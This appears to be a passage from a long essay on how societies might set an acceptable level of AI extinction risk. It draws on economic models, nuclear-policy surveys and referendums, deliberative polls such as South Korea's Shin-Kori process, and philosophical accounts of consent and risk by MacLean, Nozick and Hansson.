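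The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists call the curvature of utility and write as *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much.

| Highest acceptable extinction risk | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
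| AI raises growth to 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, and people live twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| AI makes consumption infinite at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| The same, and people live twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption adds little utility. If today's average American consumption counts as 1, the model gives a yearly utility of 7 − 1/*c* for consuming an amount *c*. Life today therefore has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Someone whose consumption would otherwise never change should accept a 1% risk of death in exchange for a permanent 6.5% rise in consumption, but a 10% risk only if her consumption tripled. No amount of money would justify a risk above 1 in 7, or about 14%. Jones's figure of 7.1% is half of this because ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway.

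Longer lives make a much bigger difference because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner would accept a risk of more than one in four even when *γ* is 3.

In a simpler version of the model, the answer depends heavily on the size of the risk. When *γ* is 1 and each year of using AI carries a 1% chance of extinction, the planner should use it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, but humanity would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly chance is 2%, the planner should never start. Doubling the risk would therefore change the decision, and the college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk moved by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed the question.

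### What the model assumes

Jones still relies partly on people's preferences. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. He derives this figure from the $10 million value of a statistical life, which is based mostly on people's choices about small risks of one person dying. The model then applies the figure to the death of everyone.

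It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the acceptable risk. In the example with utilities of 95 and 100, setting the utility of extinction at −100 instead of zero would lower the limit from 5% to 2.5%.

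Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. In the model, longer lives make the population larger, which the planner counts as a great benefit. Anyone who doubts that a larger population is better has little reason to accept the 91% figure.

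People would also choose different limits, even if they agreed about the facts. Poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so in the model they should be more willing than rich people to accept risk for growth. A single national limit would therefore be too strict for some people and too lax for others.

### Prices for a lower chance of extinction

Economists have used similar models to calculate what society should pay for a lower risk. Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within about ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. Jones calculates that the United States should spend about 16% of its GDP each year to reduce it, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The country gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. In *The Economics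 of p(doom)*, a planner would sacrifice at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction.

These calculations estimate what people should pay, but nobody seems to have asked the public what it would pay for a stated reduction in extinction risk. In the closest survey, by Coleman and colleagues, the median American respondent wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk. This is fairly close to Jones's figure, but respondents could name any percentage without paying anything themselves. A better survey would state a yearly tax on respondents' own households and ask them to vote on it.

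Actual spending is far lower. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimated that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid deflection had cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population within ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones's approach would suggest. Yet in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA should not do it.

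Chevalier suggests that people may value avoiding extinction highly but be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough to reduce such a small risk. Few voters can have known the size of the asteroid budget, let alone chosen it. Governments also have a reason to let other countries pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Her figure is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up themselves.

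### Nuclear waste in a Swiss village

In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, and support fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. In a second survey of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, and the size of the offer made no difference, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). When the researchers raised their offer to people in the village who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

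Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that the money had weakened people's sense of civic duty. Someone who would host the waste because it has to go somewhere may resent being treated as if her agreement were for sale. Some people may instead have taken a generous offer as a sign of danger, or refused in the hope of getting more.

Later votes complicate this result. Under a 1994 agreement described by Année Politique Suisse, the village would receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year, or roughly 2,000 francs per resident, for 40 years. Nidwalden, the village's canton, would get free electricity worth about the same total. The village agreed, but the canton also had to approve.

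| Survey or vote | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Survey of the village, no payment | 51% |
| Survey of the village, payment to each resident | 25% |
| Village vote on hosting the repository, 1994 | 63% |
| Canton vote, 1995 | 47.5% |
| Canton vote on a test gallery only, 2002 | 42.5% |
| Canton vote, 2011 | 20% |

The 1994 and 1995 results are from *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, and the 2002 and 2011 results are from Nuclear Engineering International and World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*.

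Support in the village vote was 12 points higher than in the survey without payment and 38 points higher than in the survey with it, although the survey results implied that an offer of money would lead to a clear defeat. The form of the payment may explain part of the difference, because money for a village's schools and roads looks less like a bribe than a cheque to each resident does. The vote also followed a year of public debate, and people who did not vote may have been less favourable than those who did.

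The study is good evidence that an offer of money can change what a question means to people, but only weak evidence that real communities reject compensation. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in a randomised choice experiment in 2022 that payments could make people more willing to live near nuclear waste. Researchers who ask about AI should therefore distinguish benefits that the technology itself would bring, such as new medicines, from payments that a company or government would offer for accepting the risk. People might be more likely to refuse a 1% chance of extinction if they were offered $10,000 a year to accept it than if they were offered nothing.

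The votes also show that a survey's result can depend heavily on whom it includes. The village voted yes and the canton voted no, so a survey of either would have misrepresented the other. Whether a majority in one place should be allowed to accept a risk for people elsewhere is a separate question.

### Polls before a nuclear referendum

Swiss voters also decided in November 2016 whether to limit the life of nuclear power stations to 45 years. According to Fortune (2016), the limit would have closed three of the country's reactors the following year, and nuclear power provided about a third of Swiss electricity. Polls for the national broadcaster put support for the limit at 57% in October and 48% in mid-November, and about 45% voted for it.

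The second poll forecast the result fairly well, but the first did not. During the campaign, opponents warned that Switzerland would have to import electricity from coal and that reactor owners could claim compensation. People who had liked the idea of closing old reactors probably became less keen when they heard these warnings. A poll on AI extinction is much more like the October poll, because respondents usually hear about the policy and answer within a minute, without a campaign in which each side can criticise the other.

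Six months later, 58% of Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new nuclear power stations. Many voters must have opposed both closing old reactors early and building new ones. This is consistent with the tendency to prefer existing arrangements, but it is also reasonable. The country had already paid for the old reactors and depended on their electricity, and the ban did not require it to shut any of them down. Accurate polls could therefore show the same voters as tolerant or intolerant of nuclear risk, depending on whether they asked about closing old reactors or building new ones.

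### What paired choices reveal about AI

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a choice experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. The computer chose these features at random, so the effect of a feature is the difference in how often people picked proposals with it and proposals with the alternative.

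People picked proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People favored safety in every country, though in China the difference was small and could be due to chance.

The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety in a direct comparison. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not decide the choice. The figures imply that in the remaining pairs, people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. The main analysis also includes people who failed an attention check, and their careless answers probably narrowed the gap.

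This method has an advantage over asking whether people support safety, since nearly everyone would say yes to that. It also has some record of predicting behaviour. Some Swiss towns used to hold secret votes on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared those votes with several kinds of survey. Surveys using paired choices did best, estimating the effects of features such as an applicant's country of origin to within about two percentage points, on average, of their effects on the real votes. But those voters were judging familiar kinds of applicants and knew what a yes or no would do.

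None of the proposals in the AI experiment stated a probability of harm, a tax or a delay, so the results don't show how much safety people wanted or what they would give up for it. A person who chose safety might give up ten years of medical progress for it, or nothing at all. Respondents could also have taken "AI harms" to mean unfair dismissal, police surveillance or extinction. Even the less popular proposals got average ratings above the middle of the scale, so many people who picked safety also liked innovation and chose between them only because the survey required it.

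The average also doesn't show how strongly individuals feel. A 61% share could mean that everyone leans slightly towards safety, or that about a fifth of people always choose it and the rest choose at random. Voters in the second case would be much harder to win over with promises of growth. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety standards beat every alternative policy, but that ranking doesn't show how much risk voters think should remain under those standards.

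Researchers could run an experiment on AI that varies the chance of extinction, the expected medical benefits, the length of any delay and the cost to each household. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes a similar experiment, in which people weighed their risk of infection against deaths, the country's economic losses and their own income. One version raised the highest infection risk from 25% to 35% to check whether the size of the risk mattered. An experiment on AI would need to compare risks much further apart, such as 1% and one in a million.

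Some people would choose the proposal with the lowest extinction risk every time, whatever it cost. Standard analysis would still average their choices with everyone else's to produce a price per percentage point of risk. Researchers would have to report these people separately, because they would not accept a greater risk at any price in the survey.

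## Deliberative forums and informed opinion

Most people answer a survey question about catastrophe within a minute or two, often without having thought about the subject before. Supporters of deliberative forums want people to learn about the subject and argue about it with one another before they answer. They distinguish people's values from their beliefs. Suppose a mother opposes a nuclear power station because she greatly overestimates how many people an accident there could kill. Correcting that mistake might lead her to an answer that better serves her concern for her children. Other participants might also raise things she has not considered, such as the effect of coal smoke on children's lungs.

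Nobody can directly observe a participant's values to check whether her answer after deliberation fits them better than her first one. She might have changed her mind because one speaker was charming or she was tired of disagreeing with her group. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether participants learn anything and whether their choices match the priorities they state.

### From random selection to a final vote

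The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite some of the respondents to an event. Participants receive briefing material with the arguments for each option, then discuss it in small groups with a moderator who gives no opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree. At the end, participants privately answer the original questions again.

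In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, Fishkin also recommends a control group of people who answer the final questions without attending the forum. If their opinions change as well, the cause may be something in the news.

A citizens' assembly also selects its members at random and gives them briefings and access to experts, but it is usually smaller, often around 100 people, and meets over several weekends. Its members write recommendations together and vote on them. The government therefore gets reasons and details as well as percentages, but members have more cause to compromise. A deliberative poll suits questions about acceptable risk better, because each person can name a different limit.

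### Two unfinished reactors

South Korea held a version of a deliberative poll in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Moon Jae-in had promised during his presidential campaign to cancel them. By the time he took office, construction was nearly 30% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017). Moon suspended the work and said he would follow the participants' decision "no matter what".

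A commission with no energy specialists ran the process. Neutral institutions nominated 29 people, the nuclear industry and anti-nuclear groups removed 12, and the government then chose eight members and a chair (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018, *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process*). The online case library Participedia describes the stages of the process.

| Stage in 2017 | What happened |
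|---|---|
| First survey | The commission surveyed 20,000 people, and 5,981 were willing to take part |
| Selection | It drew 500 of these at random, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors |
| 16 September | 478 people attended an introductory meeting |
| 21 September to 7 October | The commission released 11 online lectures and posted a 70-page sourcebook to participants |
| 13 to 15 October | 471 people attended a three-day forum and answered the final survey |

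Each side wrote one chapter of the sourcebook, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. The forum had four sessions, each with presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and questions to the experts. Each group could ask each side one question.

In the first survey, 36.6% of people wanted construction to resume, 27.6% wanted to cancel it and 35.8% were undecided. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 participants were undecided just before the three-day forum and about 13 were undecided afterwards. When everyone had to choose in the final survey, 59.5% voted to resume and 40.5% to cancel.

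Support for the reactors therefore rose by 23 percentage points, but opposition also rose by 13. Among people who had an opinion at the start, 57% had favoured resuming, which is close to the final result. On net, the process mainly led undecided people to make up their minds, and they leaned only a little more towards the reactors than those who already had an opinion. Some people may have switched sides without changing the totals much. The commission's chair said many participants in their twenties and thirties had changed their views.

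Participants seem to have learned, as their average score on factual questions rose from 2.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.0. Their votes also seem to have reflected their priorities. People who considered safety and the environment less important were more likely to vote for the reactors, as were those who cared more about a stable and cheap electricity supply. However, some may have adjusted their stated priorities to suit a choice they had already made.

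Participants as a whole rated safety the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7. In a separate question, 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to maintain it and 9.7% wanted to increase it. At least one in eight must therefore have voted both to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that they considered finishing the reactors the practical choice because renewable energy could not replace them immediately. Swiss voters had chosen a similar combination by referendum a few months earlier.

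None of this shows what chance of a nuclear accident the participants would accept. Someone who voted to resume might have thought an accident was almost impossible, or might have thought it was fairly likely but that the electricity was worth the risk.

The government accepted both results within days. Construction resumed, and under a new energy plan, the number of reactors would fall to 14 by 2038. But Yoon Suk Yeol, who became president in 2022, abandoned the phase-out and revived two other reactors that Moon's government had shelved.

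Deliberation does not always make people more favourable to nuclear power. Japan's government held a deliberative poll in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, and support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, notes that the Japanese participants were much less representative of the population than the Korean ones.

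### GM Nation

In 2003, Britain held a national debate, called GM Nation, on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government promised to consider the public's views alongside those of its expert advisers. People chose whether to take part, and anyone could attend a public meeting or fill in a feedback form. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that people returned 36,557 forms. On 54% of these, people said GM crops should never be grown in the UK, and on 2% they said the crops were acceptable in any circumstances.

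GM Nation collected almost 80 forms for every participant in the final Korean survey, but its figures are a much poorer guide to national opinion. Campaigners had far more reason to spend an evening at a GM Nation meeting, and to bring their friends, than people who didn't care about GM crops. More forms from the same kinds of people would not have solved this problem.

The organisers had expected the objection and also recruited ten discussion groups, leaving out people who already knew a lot about GM crops or were involved in the controversy. According to The Open University, each group met at the beginning and end of the debate. Members began with milder views than people who returned forms, but became more worried as they learned more. A representative survey by the debate's independent evaluators also suggested that outright opposition was less common than the forms implied. The public's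 unease was real, but self-selection among people who returned forms seems to have exaggerated it.

The government had not promised to follow the result, and in 2004 it approved one type of GM maize in principle. The manufacturer then withdrew the maize.

### Forums on AI and an evening at Harvard

Public deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with how companies and governments should use it. In 2025, for example, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, announced a forum with technology companies including Meta about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. A forum like this can show whether people want an agent to ask permission before spending their money. No public deliberation on AI in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked participants what chance of catastrophe they would accept.

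Attendees at one public event did say how likely they thought a catastrophe was. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

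| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

About 180 people attended, and the table covers the 89 whose before and after answers could be matched. The median rose by one answer range, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because 54 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 moved up and none moved down. Of the 10 who described their familiarity as expert, none moved up and 2 moved down.

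The lowest answer was "Under 5%", labelled "very unlikely or impossible". A person who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 4%, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%. The survey therefore could not have detected a 40,000-fold drop from 4% to one in a million. The label may also have suggested that anything below 5% was hardly worth distinguishing from zero.

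The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. Some people may also have raised their estimates because they felt the event called for it, although the survey was anonymous.

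Kestin did raise counterarguments, including the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. But the event had one invited advocate and nobody assigned to defend the opposite view. It also lacked a random sample, briefing material from several sides, and small groups. It shows that an hour of argument can change some people's estimates, but not what a cross-section of the public would conclude after hearing a strong case for each side.

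### When discussion removes a framing effect

In a 2003 experiment, the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested whether discussion protects people from framing. Participants read one of two versions of an article about limits on political donations, one emphasising free speech and the other the influence of special interests. The two versions pushed opinions in different directions among people who didn't discuss the article and among those who discussed it only with others who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that included readers of both versions.

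Druckman tested equivalence framing in 2004, using choices that included Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Discussion between people who had read different versions greatly reduced the framing effect and often removed it, as did showing people the other version. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced it less.

These results are encouraging for deliberation, but they also show a weakness in most forums, where everyone reads the same briefing. If the briefing describes an AI risk only as "a 99% chance humanity survives", no participant has read the equivalent "1% chance humanity does not survive", and discussion may not remove the effect of the wording. Organisers could give members of each group different versions to read. No published study seems to have tested whether this would also reduce the much larger effects of number formats, such as the difference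 between answers in percentages and in odds.

Discussion can also make opinions more extreme. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals and conservatives met separately. The liberals generally became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments people hear will favour that side, and some members may want to look at least as committed as the others.

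A related experiment gives more reason to worry about asking a forum to name a maximum risk. Schkade, Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had about 3,000 people judge legal cases alone and then in mock juries of six. The juries usually awarded more in damages than their typical member had wanted beforehand. In about a quarter of the juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had first suggested. People have no natural reference point for choosing either a dollar award or a tolerable probability, so a few confident speakers may have a lot of influence.

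Fishkin replies that deliberative polls use mixed groups, trained moderators and balanced briefings, and ask for private answers instead of a group verdict. He and his colleagues found no consistent tendency for groups to move towards extremes in discussions from 21 deliberative polls. This is good evidence about well-run deliberative polls, though Fishkin has an obvious interest in the method. It is less reassuring about AI, because few groups in those polls were probably as lopsided as the Harvard audience.

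### The briefing as a frame

Critics of AI coverage often complain that words like "think" and "decide" make people imagine AI systems as human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language in a briefing changes readers' opinions. They gave Americans seven- or eight-page packets about either chatbot technology or the recommendation systems used by shops and streaming services. In one version, the wording was that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", which the other version replaced with "the mechanisms behind them".

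A fifth group read articles about severe dangers from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 815 passed a comprehension test.

The humanlike wording made little or no difference to opinions on almost every question. The articles about danger made readers noticeably more negative about AI's effect on society. The evidence for this is very strong, as the observed change was about 147,000 times more likely if the average opinion had moved than if it had not. Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but they were asked different questions before and after reading, which may explain part of the change. Even these articles didn't clearly change opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI.

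The choice of facts and arguments therefore seems to matter more than humanlike wording, at least after a single reading. The danger packet was a case of emphasis framing, and its readers may have been right to change their minds. But a forum's organisers have to choose what to include, and no selection is neutral. A briefing on AI risk could include the superforecasters' estimates, the specialists' much higher ones, or both, and it could mention the drawbacks of delay or leave them out.

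When each side writes its own chapter of the sourcebook, as in South Korea, the two sides argue over what each may claim. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that 12 of the 19 passages its side objected to in the opposing chapter were left unchanged. Of the other seven, two were changed and five were given footnotes. Experts checked the sourcebook's numerical claims, but nobody reviewed its other arguments.

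The last thing participants hear may also influence them too much. In the final Korean survey, many written comments asked for compensation or safety measures for people living near reactors. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, found that the earlier materials had barely mentioned compensation. However, anti-nuclear campaigners had described local residents' suffering in a presentation just before the survey. This is good evidence that the presentation affected what people wrote about, but not that it changed their votes, and the campaigners lost the vote. Organisers could reduce the problem by varying the order of the final speeches between rooms.

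### Who sets the question and who pays

The organisers of a forum also decide what it is about. In *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021), critics of the Korean process object that the government asked participants to decide on two reactors, a relatively minor issue, instead of on nuclear power as a whole. It also gave the process only three months, to avoid delaying its electricity plan, and refused requests to give more places to young people and people living near the plants. A forum on AI could reach very different conclusions if a government asked "How should companies test advanced AI?" instead of "Should anyone build it?"

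Careful deliberation is expensive. Kim and colleagues note in their 2018 study that the organisations that ran the Korean forum received about 2 billion won (around $1.75 million, or $3,700 per participant). The three-month halt in construction cost about 50 times as much. Each participant received 850,000 won (about $740) and accommodation. Even so, some complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to speak, especially since they had to spend part of it agreeing on questions.

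This expense keeps samples small. The Korean poll's margin of error was about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to show a clear majority. For an assembly of 100 people, it would be about 10 points. The uncertainty would be much greater if members named the highest extinction risk they would accept. With 100 answers ranked by size, the public's median could plausibly lie anywhere between the 40th and the 60th. If those two answers were one in a million and one in a thousand, the assembly would have narrowed the limit only to within a factor of 1,000. People in the same discussion group also influence one another, so 100 members provide less information than 100 separate interviews.

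Random selection does not remove self-selection. About 70% of the people in the first Korean survey did not volunteer for the forum. The commission could match its participants to the public by age, sex and opinion on the reactors, but not by interest in debating energy policy for three days.

As participants in a deliberative forum become better informed, they become less like the public they represent. Gallup Korea's polls found the general public split over the reactors during the process, according to *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors* (Lim, September 2017). The commission televised some debates and held others around the country, but the regional ones attracted little interest. Most Koreans therefore learned the participants' decision without following the reasoning behind it. There was little protest, perhaps because people trusted the process, but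 Moon also had an approval rating of about 80% at the time.

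## Whether a survey answer can count as consent

If a forum of well-informed citizens accepted a small risk of extinction, a government would know their opinion, but nobody would necessarily have permission to impose the risk. Giving consent is different from stating an opinion. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a competent adult's consent can permit an act that would otherwise violate her rights. The philosopher Douglas MacLean (2006), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, gives the example of life-saving surgery, which consent distinguishes from an armed assault.

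Most rules about valid consent come from medicine. Judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. The code calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes. The usual conditions for valid consent today are that a person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees voluntarily, could have refused, and can later change her mind.

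### The conditions of valid consent

A doctor must tell a patient about the risks of an operation and the alternatives to it. Researchers could give survey respondents the same information about AI in a long briefing, but not in a one-line question. Even a long briefing could not include an agreed probability of extinction, because there isn't one. But patients can validly consent to experimental treatments with unknown risks if doctors tell them so, and the lack of an agreed figure therefore doesn't rule out consent.

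Understanding is a bigger problem, and not only because people struggle with small probabilities. A person who consents also has to understand that she is giving consent, what she is permitting and how to refuse. Someone who ticks "acceptable" in an online poll thinks she is giving an opinion, and would be surprised if an AI company treated her answer like a signed hospital consent form. *Informed Consent*, an article in another encyclopedia, lists elements of consent taken from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The list includes a separate step, authorisation, which ordinary surveys lack.

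People usually answer surveys voluntarily, but they may accept a risk only because refusing it seems pointless. Suppose a company says that a less careful rival will build the same AI anyway. Someone who then prefers the careful company hasn't thereby agreed that either company may impose the risk. Similarly, a shopkeeper who pays one gang for protection because another gang would be worse hasn't agreed that anyone may charge her for it.

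A real power to refuse is even harder to provide. In 1748, the philosopher David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in its country to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Nobody can leave the planet to avoid an extinction risk, and one respondent's refusal doesn't stop anyone from imposing it. A binding referendum would let voters refuse as a group but not individually.

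The Nuremberg Code also lets a subject end an experiment, whereas nobody could withdraw consent after an extinction. This alone doesn't make consent to the risk invalid, since a patient can validly consent to an amputation that she can't undo. She can change her mind until the surgeon starts cutting, but with AI, people may not know which step is irreversible. A public that approved the training of a powerful system could withdraw its consent before release only if the system was still under control by then.

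### Tacit, indirect and hypothetical consent

These conditions are so strict that few public decisions could meet them. In the abstract of *Risk and Consent* (1982), MacLean calls consent the most promising way to justify central decisions that impose risks, but he considers actual consent impossible to obtain from large numbers of people. If everyone had a veto, any resident could stop everyone else from driving in her town. MacLean describes three substitute models of consent, each of which could justify more decisions than the one before but is more controversial.

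Consent can be tacit, meaning that people show it by what they do. MacLean admits he doesn't know how pedestrians consent to the danger from his car, but thinks some tacit consent must be involved. The same claim would be implausible for someone who uses a chatbot to write emails. If she stopped, her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe would hardly change, so her use of the chatbot is little evidence of whether she accepts that risk.

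Citizens can also consent indirectly, through the governments they elect. A risk limit set by a legislature would have a better claim to their consent than one set by a pollster, because they can vote the legislators out. But most people vote on other issues, and few legislators have campaigned on a maximum acceptable extinction risk. In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986), MacLean asks how regulators can appeal to the consent of the governed when the governed disagree. Regulators can't answer this by pointing to an election in which the candidates never discussed the risk.

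Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably agree if she could. Survey questions about acceptable risk often have the same form, such as "Would you accept this chance of extinction if the technology brought these benefits?" The answers are therefore some evidence of hypothetical consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. The surgeon also relies on a guess only because the patient can't answer, whereas most people can be asked for their actual consent.

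It is also hard to decide what people would agree to. John Rawls and John Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains, Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average well-being.

Harsanyi's rule gives a fairly clear answer for a one-in-a-million extinction risk if only the lives of existing people count. A 40-year-old who expects to live another 45 years would lose about 24 minutes of life expectancy, so she should accept the risk for an expected benefit worth an extra hour of life. Even a rule that considers only the worst possible outcome doesn't clearly favour refusal. It would if everyone were otherwise safe, but people already die young of diseases that AI might cure.

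Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that no single rule for decisions under risk would win everyone's agreement in such a thought experiment. If philosophers assume that everyone uses the same rule, that rule determines the outcome and the agreement adds nothing. A survey avoids this assumption because respondents can use whatever rules they like.

### Nozick on rights and compensation

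In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates someone's rights. If a person's right not to be killed covers every tiny chance of being killed, nobody may drive near her. Otherwise, the right must begin to apply at some probability, and Nozick saw no principled way to choose one. People who believe in such rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they set no minimum size for certain harms, and it is hard to see why they should set a minimum probability for uncertain ones.

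On this view, a company can't justify a one-in-a-million extinction risk just by saying it is small. It might instead offer compensation, which Endörfer treats as a compromise for very beneficial activities, since banning them would give up too much benefit and leaving the victims to bear the losses would be unfair. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive the money.

The company could pay everyone in advance for accepting the risk. At the American figure of $10 million per statistical life, it would pay each person $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, or $80 billion for the whole world. For a 1% risk, it would pay $100,000 each, or $800 trillion, about seven times the world's yearly output. Poorer people might accept less, so these totals are probably too high, but the second is 10,000 times the first.

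Fully compensating people for a harm isn't the same as having their permission. Nozick objected that if people could harm others whenever they paid afterwards, everyone would live in fear, including those who were never harmed. People may also resent being offered money, as some of the Swiss villagers seem to have done.

Nozick thought that people who ban a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop from doing it. If a society forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, it should compensate him, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. Nozick didn't extend this to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on others. AI developers could claim compensation for a ban only if their work is more like driving, and Stuart Russell clearly thinks it is more like Russian roulette.

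### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks when something else can override it. He rejects allowing any risk whose total benefits outweigh it, because this would let some people endanger others for their own gain. Requiring a benefit for each exposed person would be too strict, since a stranger's car journey usually doesn't benefit the pedestrians he passes.

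Hansson's solution is to look at exchanges of risk. You may expose me to the danger of your driving if I may expose you to the danger of mine. People can also exchange different risks, as when two people each live near a factory that makes goods for the other. An exchange can still be unfair if one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. He therefore allows a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

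Suppose a company's new AI system carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A farmer without electricity would bear the same risk as the company's shareholders. If the system produced a cheap malaria vaccine that cut her risk of death by much more than one in a million, and she got a fair share of its other benefits, Hansson's rule could permit the system. If nearly all the gains went to the shareholders and to customers in rich countries, the rule would forbid it. The distribution of benefits could matter more than whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten million.

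The rule doesn't require the farmer's agreement. A survey could help a government find out what she would count as an advantage, but a large majority in favour would not make an unfair arrangement fair.

Hansson also explains why expected deaths are a less useful guide to extinction than to road safety. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out over many accidents. No later good luck could make up for an extinction, so a government that minimises expected deaths can't rely on the usual argument that its losses will even out in the long run.

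### Prospects beforehand and complaints afterwards

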